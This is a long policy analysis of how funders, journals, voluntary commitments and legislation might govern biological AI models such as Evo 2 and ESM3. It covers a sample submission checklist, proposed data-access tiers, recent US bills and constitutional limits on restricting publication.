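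They were firmer about extending such methods to pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports their view that researchers should not generate genomes of these pathogens, because existing countermeasures might not contain them. They wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not", and recommended adapting current safety frameworks to this kind of AI and keeping sensitive viral sequences out of training data.

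In *AI is designing viruses*, Ball warns against overstating the danger, because someone who wanted to cause harm would probably find cruder methods easier. Ball still agrees that oversight urgently needs to improve, since it depends partly on voluntary guidelines that researchers wrote themselves.

Inglesby and Hanke looked mainly to bodies such as NIH and the WHO for new rules, but journals could act on their central recommendation sooner. A group of leading journals could announce that they will not publish work that uses AI to generate complete genomes of viruses that infect people, animals or plants, unless a public health body approved the project in advance. The purpose would be to put researchers off this narrow area, which is the effect Campbell feared limits on publication would have on young researchers in a field. The announcement would place very little burden on journals and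 would discourage researchers before they began, when the prospect of refusal can still prevent the work.

### Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

AI researchers often publish at conferences instead of in journals, and one of the largest conferences, NeurIPS, has tried a broad condition on publication. In 2020 its organisers required every paper to include a broader-impact statement on how the work might benefit or harm society. They told authors they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

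Three studies examined what authors wrote in their broader impact statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample from the first year. Authors discussed subjects including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and differed in how specific and certain they were about the consequences.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and compared how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. It concluded that a future requirement would need better incentives, clearer guidance, and more openness and discussion. Without these, authors have little reason to write more than a few safe sentences.

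In 2021, the organisers made the statement optional, gave authors a checklist and ethics guidelines, and sent some papers to ethics reviewers, whose concerns could lead to rejection. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, studied 231 statements from that year and all publicly available ethics reviews. Authors varied in how much responsibility for preventing harm they accepted and how much they left to others. Ethics reviewers often recommended that authors add or remove text.

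All three studies examined what people wrote, so they can't establish whether the requirement changed what authors built or released. They do show that a large conference can get thousands of researchers to answer questions about misuse. The answers are likely to be more useful if the questions are narrow and somebody checks the responses.

Later versions of the NeurIPS checklist include a question much more relevant to biosecurity. Authors must say whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The organisers reject papers that lack the checklist, but authors may answer "no" and explain why. The National Academies cite this checklist in connection with proposals for manuscript checklists on responsible dissemination. The NeurIPS checklist is a sensible starting point, but an author who gives a plausible explanation can still release a risky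 model without restrictions.

### A sample submission checklist

The draft below is for any paper that introduces or further trains a biological AI model. It begins with factual questions that most authors could answer in ten minutes. Authors would provide evidence only if an answer suggests elevated risk.

**Part A: all authors**

1. Did the training data, including any added later, contain sequences from viruses that infect people, animals or plants, or from other agents that cause serious disease?
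2. Did the training or testing use new laboratory measurements of how changes to such an agent affect its behaviour?
3. Can the model design complete viral genomes, or changes that could make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to counter? Answer "yes", "no" or "not tested".
4. Has a funder, university or government body limited what you may release?
5. Have you already released any weights, code or training data? If so, say where and when.

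**Part B: authors who answered "yes" to any of questions 1 to 4, or "not tested" to question 3**

6. What is the model's risk level, and which independent reviewer confirmed it? Give the review's reference number.
7. What tests did you run for capabilities of concern? Send the results to the editor in confidence.
8. Who may obtain the weights and data, who decides on requests, and how long is the host's funding secure?
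9. How can peer reviewers run the model, and how can readers check your main results?
10. What have you left out of the paper, why, and when will someone reconsider the decision?

The editor would read Part A before sending the paper to peer reviewers and could excuse authors from Part B if the risk was plainly low. For a higher-risk model, the editor would ask a biosecurity specialist to check Part B, and would publish the paper only after the host had confirmed that it held the restricted files. The editor would reject the paper if the authors released those files openly during review. If the journal learned after publication that an answer was false, it would publish a notice and inform the authors' employer and funder.

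The gene therapy laboratory would answer "yes" to question 1, because even a harmless virus that carries a treatment into cells infects people. If its funder had imposed the sample grant clause, the laboratory would have the test results, the reviewer's decision and the release plan ready, and could complete Part B in perhaps an hour. King and colleagues would answer "yes" to question 3 and list their September 2025 dataset under question 5. An editor could reasonably excuse them from most of Part B because their designs infect only bacteria, but would still want to know who could obtain the fine-tuned models.

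## The case for open release and voluntary commitments

Defenders of open release think grant clauses and submission checklists would burden many harmless projects to catch a few dangerous ones. When developers publish a model's weights, other scientists can test it, find its mistakes and use it for purposes the developers never considered. At the National Academies workshop, Gitter said open sharing had contributed to the rapid progress of biological AI.

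Biohub's *ESM3*, the announcement of EvolutionaryScale's protein model, lists what other researchers did with the team's earlier open models. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted one to monitor new COVID variants, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the WHO designated them. Other groups used the models to improve antibodies and to predict which human mutations cause disease. According to the Arc Institute, one team has applied Evo 2 to data from Alzheimer's patients and another has tested it on the genetics of farm animals.

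Developers naturally publicise their successes, and researchers could have done some of this work through a hosted service. But having the weights usually makes it easier to adapt a model to a new task, and researchers don't need the developer's permission to do so.

Openness also helps people check a model for dangers. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) points out that outsiders can't easily evaluate what a model can do if its training data are proprietary or under state control. A biosecurity researcher can examine Evo 2's data and test its weights without an agreement with the Arc Institute, but so can someone who wants to misuse the model.

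### Openness by default

Gitter wants the field to practise "open science by default" and to control access only where there is a very specific need. He thinks developers should consult a broad group of outside experts before release and use questionnaires to identify risks. He also wants them to think about harm long before they have anything to share, and accepts that some research may be too dangerous to do.

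Gitter's position is therefore closer to Yassif's than it may appear. Yassif told the same workshop that most computational tools do not present high risks. Gitter and Yassif differ mainly over the few that do. Yassif would put those tools under managed access, whereas Gitter thinks controlled access could stay limited if developers dealt with risks earlier.

Gitter also pointed out that older methods without AI can match AI models on certain tasks, including some predictions about viruses. If an attacker could get much the same answer from a tool that has been public for years, restricting the new model would achieve little. But this argument applies only to tasks where the older methods do about as well, and Gitter agreed that tools without AI deserve the same careful review.

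The claim that most models pose little risk is plausible, but it relies more on reasoning than on tests. In the 2025 review *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, Wheeler notes that past biological attacks mostly used natural agents or slightly modified ones. A newly designed toxin would also be self-limiting because, unlike an infectious disease, it would not spread. Experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. But Wheeler also found that, by early 2025, nobody had publicly reported a direct test of how much biological design tools could help with misuse.

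Supporters of openness also argue that it is fairer. A laboratory with little money can download open weights, adapt them to a local disease and keep using them even if the developer loses interest or funding. Under managed access, the laboratory would have to pass the legitimacy checks described earlier, which may favour established institutions.

Vinson, the *Science* editor, raised equity at the workshop without concluding that every model should be open. She described access as a spectrum and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the access rules. Her approach seems better than open release alone, because free weights are of limited use to a laboratory that can't afford the computers to run them.

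### Controls at the point where designs become physical

A protein sequence on a computer can't infect or poison anyone, so many protein designers want the main controls to apply when someone turns a design into physical material, usually by ordering synthetic DNA. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly called in March 2024 for regulating the synthesis machines instead of AI research, DailyAI reported.

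A control at the point where a design is physically made would apply whichever model produced the design, including a model built in secret or downloaded years ago. It would also not affect the many researchers who never make anything dangerous. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* notes that making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is still slow and expensive, which already limits how quickly anyone can test an AI-designed genome.

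Relying on DNA screening instead of controls on models makes safety depend entirely on the DNA suppliers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of those suppliers, told the workshop that AI-designed sequences can be harder to recognise because screening relies heavily on similarity to known ones. The new federal rules on DNA purchases are not yet in full force and won't cover every buyer. Screening is a good reason to put fewer controls on models, but it does not yet justify leaving the riskiest models without any.

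### The protein designers' commitments of 2024

The Responsible AI x Biodesign statement is the best-known voluntary effort. It grew out of a summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. According to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, computational biologists, ethicists, science publishers and White House officials attended. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* says the first signatories came from more than 20 countries.

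*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) had 186 signatories by April 2025, including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker, and Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who led the work on Evo 2. The signatories hold that the benefits of current AI for protein design "far outweigh the potential for harm", and that decisions about release should start from openness. They also say that nobody should overstate risks or use them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science.

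The statement contains ten commitments. Among other things, the signatories promise to:

- refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm;
- buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders;
- help improve that screening;
- evaluate their software continuously and address any meaningful risks;
- meet regularly, in secure settings, to review what the field can do;
- report concerning research practices.

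The signatories suggest that developers could keep these promises by testing a system before release, resolving the risks they find, and limiting the release if risks remain. They also suggest making DNA screening "a condition for publication" and supporting policies that require it. So they do not oppose compulsory rules in general, but the compulsory rules they name are for DNA suppliers and their customers, not for model developers.

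*AI and biosecurity* (2024) called the statement a crucial first step. Three of the paper's authors had also worked on the first Evo model. In January 2025, specialists in protein design and biosecurity met to turn the commitments into recommendations for scientists, policymakers and funders, as *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* records. Better DNA screening was again a priority. That month Rosetta Commons (2025), a network of laboratories that develops protein-modelling software, described its own submission to the US government on safe development, for which it had consulted scientists at two meetings and through a survey.

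### How EvolutionaryScale reviewed ESM3

Sofroniew described EvolutionaryScale's review process to the workshop. The company's staff first test a model on a fixed set of tasks relevant to risk, such as predicting the structure of viral proteins. They estimate whether the model would make harm more likely or easier, and whether leaving out some training data would help.

Outside experts then assess, against set criteria, whether the model lowers barriers to misuse and whether the benefits of release, including better preparation for epidemics, outweigh the risks. If the model needs safeguards, the company chooses among access through an API, filters on certain sequences, access for vetted partners only, and release in stages.

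For ESM3, EvolutionaryScale filtered out keywords related to pathogens as well as the viral sequences mentioned earlier. It published the weights of a version with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and offered access to ESM3 through an API. It kept the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, on its own servers, but this was not necessarily a safety measure, since a company may have commercial reasons to do so.

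The largest ESM3 model took more than 10^24 computing operations to train, over ten times the reporting threshold in the October 2023 executive order. The order did not require developers to remove any data, but EvolutionaryScale chose to do so.

### What leaving out viral data cost

The changes made ESM3 worse at some tasks, including predicting viral fitness (how well a variant of a virus functions), though Sofroniew said the model kept most of its usefulness. Virus research has produced some of the best examples of what open models can achieve, such as the early warnings about COVID variants.

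The preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports two tests of how excluding viruses from the training data affected the model. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genetic sequences of the excluded viruses. Its scores for proteins from human viruses also showed no correlation with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked.

The same scores did correlate with laboratory measurements for bacterial and human proteins, so the exclusion weakened Evo 2 mainly where its developers intended. The developers could still publish everything without checking any users, but the model is less useful to everyone who works on these viruses, including researchers whom a managed-access host would have approved.

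Later work found that others can partly undo this kind of exclusion, though it is still useful against people with little skill or time.

### Objections to the American rules of 2025 and 2026

Opponents of compulsory rules can point to what happened when the US government imposed them on laboratory research. The objections below are about experiments with pathogens, not AI models, which the July 2026 policy leaves almost entirely outside its ban.

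ASM (2026), the microbiology society whose journals handled many of the early security reviews, published a statement on July 29, a day after the policy's release. The society supports strong oversight of pathogen research but called the policy's definitions broad, its penalties high, and the line between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" research ambiguous. It expects the ban to leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research.

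SEJ reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on" all kinds of infectious disease research. According to a translation of *Science*'s article carried by 虎嗅网, Gronvall also objected that researchers may not be able to predict what an experiment will produce, since they run it to find out.

Criticism from Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist now at Stanford, is harder to dismiss as self-interest because he has long wanted tighter control of this research. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that he cautiously supported the 2025 executive order. Lipsitch said agencies could implement the 2026 policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive".

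NIH's 2025 project suspensions partly support these complaints. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 suspended. Most of those studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system. Some of the studies were meant to weaken the bacterium. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually regard it as a likely source of a sudden pandemic.

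The list included some projects that NIH's specialists had considered safe. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, overrode the specialists to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies. Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. In a statement reproduced by OncoDaily, NIH defended itself by saying that its staff should not have narrowed the list themselves.

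In a letter to NIH published by ASM (2025), 40 organisations complained that the suspensions had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. Some of the other suspended projects were antibody studies that involved no direct work with a pathogen. NIH later paused at least several more projects.

### How far the objections apply to models

The complaint about vague definitions applies fully to AI models. Whether a model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous is at least as hard to determine as whether an experiment could. A funder that used such wording and attached heavy penalties would probably deter developers from useful work on viruses. The suspensions also show that officials under political pressure may read a broad definition as widely as they can. A condition on models should therefore name the capabilities it covers, and should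 not stop a project merely because it appears on a preliminary list.

Gronvall's point about unpredictable results applies less well to AI models. Once an experiment has produced a more dangerous virus, the virus could escape. A model that turns out to have a dangerous capability is still only a file on the laboratory's computers, so the team can test it first and apply a rule about release afterward. But tests won't reveal every use. A workshop participant noted that some capabilities emerge only after release, when other people find uses the designers did not foresee.

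Managed access also disrupts research less than a laboratory ban. A suspended laboratory project produces nothing, and its staff may have to find other jobs. If a funder requires managed access to a finished model, approved scientists can still use it and the developers can still publish. The funder can also lift the restriction later if the risk proves small, whereas an open release cannot be undone. A requirement to exclude viral data would be more like a laboratory ban, since it would take a capability away from legitimate researchers too.

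Microbiologists can also fairly say that they already work under close supervision. The tuberculosis projects had passed peer review and complied with biosafety rules before they were suspended. Most developers of biological models can't make the same argument, because they face no equivalent review unless they also plan laboratory work. A modest condition would often be their first outside check.

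### Who decides under a voluntary system

The main objection to voluntary commitments is that each developer decides how careful to be. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects between 10 and 20 examples of what developers say and do about misuse. These range from a sentence acknowledging the risk to expert consultation, filtered training data and published tests.

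Even developers who take the question seriously reach different answers. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses. Its developers considered the ethics and judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. They may well be right, but they did not take the precaution that the Evo 2 and ESM3 teams thought necessary.

| Model | Precaution with viruses | Who judged the risk |
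|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Web server refuses predictions for certain viral proteins | Developers, after consulting more than 50 experts |
| ESM3 (open version) | Viral sequences removed from training data | Developers and outside experts they recruited |
| Evo 2 | Viruses of people, animals and plants left out of training data | Developers, including a biosecurity specialist |
| Protein Set Transformer | None in the training data; human viruses are a small share | Developers |

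Pannu, the biosecurity specialist on the Evo 2 paper, also argues for legislation. Her involvement shows that a voluntary process can include people who take the risks seriously. But in all four cases the developers made the final decision, and they stood to gain from release. Academics earn citations and a reputation when others use their models, and companies attract customers and investors.

A developer can influence a review even when it brings in outside reviewers. EvolutionaryScale asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones, and Sofroniew thought this might explain why they agreed so easily. By contrast, Diggans found that reviewers' opinions of the Twist Bioscience and Microsoft paper on DNA screening varied widely, and that the most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence. EvolutionaryScale's instruction probably kept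 the discussion practical, but it is questionable for open weights, which will still be available if today's hypothetical risks become real.

Signatories to the 2024 commitments should carry them out "in ways that are appropriate for them", so two laboratories could behave very differently and both claim to comply. The statement does not name anyone to check compliance, and it sets no penalty for breaking a commitment.

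Unlike funding and publication conditions, voluntary norms can reach people who want neither a grant nor a paper. Gitter told the workshop that many developers "don't care about publications" and post their models online. A respected colleague might persuade such a developer to run a safety test when a journal could not. But developers who ignore journals may also ignore pledges, and those most willing to sign were probably careful already.

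Developers can also change their minds. Sofroniew said that EvolutionaryScale would keep weighing the risks and benefits of including viral sequences in future models. That is reasonable, since excluding them hinders vaccine researchers, but under a purely voluntary system the company could restore the data without asking any outsider.

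## The case for legislation

A law could require an outside check on a model even if its developer sought neither a grant nor a journal publication. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, argued for such a law with Pannu and other colleagues in *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, August 2024). They welcomed the protein designers' voluntary commitments but pointed out that society does not rely on scientists' promises alone to protect medical research volunteers or contain live Ebola virus.

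Voluntary assessment will probably fall short because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and the field has no standard way to evaluate risk. A law would help most with the pressure to publish. If every developer of an advanced model has to wait for an evaluation, careful laboratories are no longer at a disadvantage for taking the time to do one. But a law can't supply expertise or good tests unless Congress also pays for them.

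### Which models a law would cover

Under the *Science* proposal, a federal agency could send a narrow class of models for independent evaluation before release and require safety measures if the results justified them. The rules would apply to private companies as well as universities. They would start with models trained on very large amounts of both biological data and computing power. They would also cover models trained with less computing power but on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain, such as new measurements linking viral genes to traits that matter in a pandemic.

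The article's example of a very large training run is one that uses more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold is high for biology, at about a hundred times what the largest ESM3 model took and a thousand times the October 2023 executive order's reporting threshold for biological models. At first, nearly all the models covered would therefore fall under the rule on sensitive data. The gene therapy model described earlier would probably fall outside both rules, since its data concern a harmless virus. A funder or journal that wanted checks on such models would still need its own conditions.

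Officials would presume that a model should be open and restrict it only if tests showed that it could contribute substantially to a major epidemic or pandemic. They would also have to consider how others might modify a model after its release. *AI and biosecurity* reports that within weeks of the first Evo model's release, other scientists had trained it further on data from a benign family of human viruses, a type of data its developers had deliberately left out.

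Pannu wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to define which models need oversight, and in December 2025 asked Congress to have it revisit the definition at least every six months. The proposal answers the common objection that technology changes faster than statutes, but it would also give one agency considerable discretion over what counts as dangerous.

An American law would reach many of the leading developers. Of the 59 publications on biological models that Bloomfield and his co-authors examined for the *Science* article, 58% had at least one US author, as did 18 of the 20 models that took the most computing power to train. They still wanted other governments to adopt similar rules, because developers could otherwise move to the countries with the weakest ones.

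### Biosecurity Data Levels

A second proposal would control the data that models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Despite the similar name, these are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | Broad type of data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
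| BDL-1 | General sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs of what they do |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a specific purpose, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to people | Users who pass advance screening, in a secure environment with extra monitoring |

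The secure environments would resemble those that already hold medical records, such as OpenSAFELY in England, where researchers send their code to the data and staff check the results before release. For the most hazardous data, the operator would also bar researchers from taking out the weights of any model they had trained there. A laboratory that used such data could publish its findings but not post the model on a public repository.

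The rules would apply only to new data. Lead researchers would classify their data before collecting any, and a trained institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would write the rules and review the most concerning types of experiment itself or through a smaller panel. A public body would therefore decide how researchers could share the riskiest data before anyone else saw it.

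Bloomfield and colleagues want a statute partly because NIH's biosafety rules and the American policies on dual-use research apply only to institutions that take federal money. They also distrust self-regulation. NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, has left much of the enforcement of its rules to committees at the institutions it funds, whose members may not be objective about their colleagues' work. Their own plan retains some of this problem because institutional committees could still check most classifications, although researchers could appeal to an independent body.

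The framework assumes that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data. The poor performance of Evo 2 and ESM3 on viral tasks supports this. But the authors acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus functions from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. If models can learn enough from sequences that are already public, restricting new measurements will achieve much less, and the levels will need revision.

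If the assumption holds, defenders of open release would also benefit, because a public model is less worrying when the data needed to make it dangerous are hard to get. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists could share results quickly.

### What Congress has considered

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme covering listed agents and toxins. Congress has also not given any agency broad authority over AI. Harvard's Belfer Center finds that the country lacks a comprehensive federal system for reviewing advanced AI models before deployment.

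The administration accepts that its July 2026 policy can't cover everyone without a statute, and the U.S. government has assigned a working group to explore options that would cover private funding. An estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That estimate covers only pathogen research, so it doesn't show what share of model development a funding rule would miss.

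Congress has made the most progress on DNA orders, where legislation has an unusually broad coalition of supporters. An open letter of June 3, 2026, reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), called on lawmakers to make screening compulsory for DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines. It also asked that suppliers record orders so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed. According to GEN, the supporters included the heads of major AI laboratories, AI sceptics, life scientists and former White House officials. The signatories described the evidence on present-day AI risks as "genuinely mixed" and argued that screening was worthwhile whatever one thought about AI.

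Suppliers that screen have their own reason to support a law, because they bear a cost that competitors avoid by not screening. NTI points out that a rule tied to federal grants can reduce this disadvantage but can't remove it.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the main Senate bill, S. 3741, in January 2026 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

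In July the House passed a milder bill, H.R. 3029, which directs NIST to carry out research and lead the development of consensus standards (Congressional Record, 2026). Better standards would make compulsory screening easier to enforce, but the bill does not require suppliers to screen.

Bills that do not become law before the new Congress opens in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to merge the two bills and pass the result early in that Congress.

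Other bills deal more directly with AI. S. 4069 would have NIST set standards for making biological datasets ready for use in AI, and S. 3952 includes provisions against the use of AI to develop biological and other threats, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2026 Senator Todd Young proposed a Web of Biological Data, a single point of entry to high-quality data for researchers, according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026). Pannu had earlier urged Congress to advance legislation for such a system with tiers of access, which could incorporate something like the BDLs. S. 854, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a board to review proposed federal funding for high-risk life science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

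None of these bills appears to require developers to have biological models evaluated before release. There is agreement on DNA screening, but its supporters have not agreed on controls for models. Many protein designers favour screening partly because they hope it will make such controls unnecessary.

### Proposals in Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU. In their article on screening policy, Mehta and Hopkins report that member states would audit suppliers according to risk, that penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and that adoption is expected in 2027. Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary and has no penalty comparable to the loss of an American grant.

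These measures also cover DNA but not AI models. The EU's AI Act excludes models used exclusively for scientific research, so a European university that builds a risky biological model could fall outside both laws. The misuse question on its grant application might be the only formal check it faces.

### Whether funders should act first

Legislation is slow, and defenders of grant conditions can fairly ask why anyone should wait for it. *Know your scientist* argues that NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy could require universities to vet who uses biological AI tools as a condition of funding, probably without any new law. Writing about AI policy more generally, Bateyko and Levy (2025) describe discretionary grants as a "hidden lever" that scholars have overlooked.

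Bloomfield accepts much of this. An early draft of his history of NIH, *The Republic of Science Grants*, shows how the agency has used its money, data and prestige to test rules that other bodies later adopted and Congress eventually enacted. The BDL proposal likewise asks NIH to write a first version of the data rules if Congress can't act quickly.

Bloomfield thinks grantmakers are poor at enforcing their own rules and at noticing when researchers have too much autonomy. He would hand oversight to a tougher agency when serious errors are hard to spot, when academic incentives conflict strongly with the public interest, or when a mistake could be disastrous. The riskiest biological models seem to meet all three conditions. Since most models meet none, there is a good argument for a law that covers only the riskiest.

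A statute could also protect researchers from a repeat of the tuberculosis suspensions of 2025. Congress could write deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal into law, and a later administration could not remove them by issuing a new policy. American rules on risky biology have changed so often since 2012 that this stability would be useful to researchers and regulators.

### Free speech and prior restraint

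The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what such a law could do. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government order that prevents publication rather than penalizing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

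The closest precedent involving dangerous science, however, gives weak support for restricting publication. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design, but biology has no equivalent statute. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so higher courts never settled the question.

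A law that let officials block papers about biological models would therefore be hard to defend. A law requiring a safety test before developers release weights might be easier to defend, because the government could argue that it was regulating a tool for what it can do, though it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are long lists of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas, so the comparison with source code is weaker, but a developer could still argue that sharing them is part of scientific communication.

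The procedure would matter too. When the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films in 1965, it held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The deadlines and appeals in the BDL proposal would help it meet a similar standard. The proposal's advance review of the riskiest data is still the part most open to challenge, particularly where a private laboratory produced the data with its own money.

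### What the government may ask for in return for a grant

Officials have more freedom to set rules for research that the government funds. Nobody has a right to a grant, and the government may decide which projects to support and how recipients should carry them out. But under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, it may not use funding to make recipients give up rights outside the funded project.

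Two Supreme Court decisions show roughly which conditions on speech the government can attach to funding. In 1991 the Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion, partly because the clinics could still do so in separate programmes. In 2013 it struck down a requirement that organisations receiving money to fight HIV and AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because that condition also controlled what they said outside the funded work.

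By this reasoning, NIH could probably require a laboratory to test a model that NIH paid for. It would have a much weaker case for telling a university what its privately funded laboratories could publish. The July 2026 policy asks universities to identify and report risky work that others fund, which is less intrusive than controlling what the universities publish about it.

Even within a funded project, the government can go too far in controlling publication. In 1991 a federal district court sided with Stanford University against an NIH contract term that would have let officials block the release of preliminary results from artificial heart research. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but an agency would be wise to limit its conditions to testing and to the release of weights and sensitive data, without restricting the paper itself.

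Woolhandler (2026) describes the present administration's claims of "vast executive discretion" over grants and contracts, including a government lawyer's argument, in Harvard's challenge to funding cuts, that officials could direct public money as they saw fit. A federal judge ruled for Harvard in September 2025, partly on free-speech grounds. Researchers may also struggle to find the right court. In August 2025, the Supreme Court indicated by five votes to four that researchers contesting the termination of their NIH grants probably had to take those claims to a court that handles contract disputes. A laboratory can therefore lose years of work because of a condition that is unlawful.

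### The 1985 directive on open research

When *Science* published the 1918 influenza paper, Donald Kennedy relied on National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Agencies may classify such research at a federally funded university, but they may not otherwise restrict how researchers conduct or report it unless a statute allows them to.

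That exception strengthens the case for legislation. An agency would go against the directive if it required a university to get approval before publishing unclassified work on a model, but Congress could create a narrow exception for the riskiest models or data. Classification is a poor substitute because most university laboratories lack secure facilities and many employ foreign researchers who could not get clearance.

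The directive is presidential policy, so a president can change it without Congress's approval, and it does not protect a company's proprietary research. Its drafters were thinking of scientific papers, and it is unclear whether they would have counted releasing a trained model as reporting results.

### Why a journal or foundation may ask for more

The First Amendment restrains only governments, so it does not stop a private journal from refusing a paper. The journal also has free-speech rights. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that Florida could not force a newspaper to print replies from political candidates it had criticised, and the same principle would make it very hard for a government to force *Science* to publish a model the journal considered dangerous.

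A private foundation can likewise attach almost any lawful terms to its grants, and NSDD-189 does not bind it. NTI's suggested terms for members of its Bio Funders Compact would let a funder review data and publications before researchers disclose them. An American agency that put the same clause in a university grant would invite a challenge under both the First Amendment and NSDD-189. CEPI or Sentinel Bio can include the clause, and a researcher who objects can look for funding elsewhere.

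Private bodies still have to obey other laws. If leading journals jointly agreed to refuse certain papers, for example, they would need advice on competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals.

Officials can't avoid the constitutional limits by getting journals to act for them, either. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf, though they may try to persuade them. The July 2026 policy stays within that limit by suggesting that editors consider stricter review. If an agency threatened to bar its grantees from publishing in journals that declined, a court might well treat the resulting checks as the government's own.

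Journals' and foundations' freedom to ask more of researchers also leaves researchers with less protection. If a journal rejects a paper on security grounds, its author has no constitutional claim against the journal and usually no right to a hearing or to a decision by a fixed date. Journals and foundations that adopt safety conditions would have to provide those protections voluntarily, by publishing their criteria and letting someone who wasn't involved in the original decision hear appeals.

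## Do conditions reach the people who build the models?

Grant and publication conditions bind only developers who want a grant or want to publish. Nobody appears to have counted how many biological AI models these conditions cover, but two recent surveys allow a rough estimate.

### Who builds the models

Sentinel Bio, one of the three signatories of the Bio Funders Compact, commissioned Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published on April 26, 2026. Epoch AI searched academic databases and preprint servers, found about 34,000 candidate papers, and used language models to pick out those that introduced an AI model for biology. It found 1,196 models from September 2024 onwards. Its staff reviewed by hand the 72 they considered notable, for example because a paper had appeared in *Nature* or *Science* or had more than 100 citations.

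*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, puts Epoch AI's previous dataset at more than 360 models. That dataset covered a different period and fewer categories, so comparing the two totals doesn't show how fast the field is growing.

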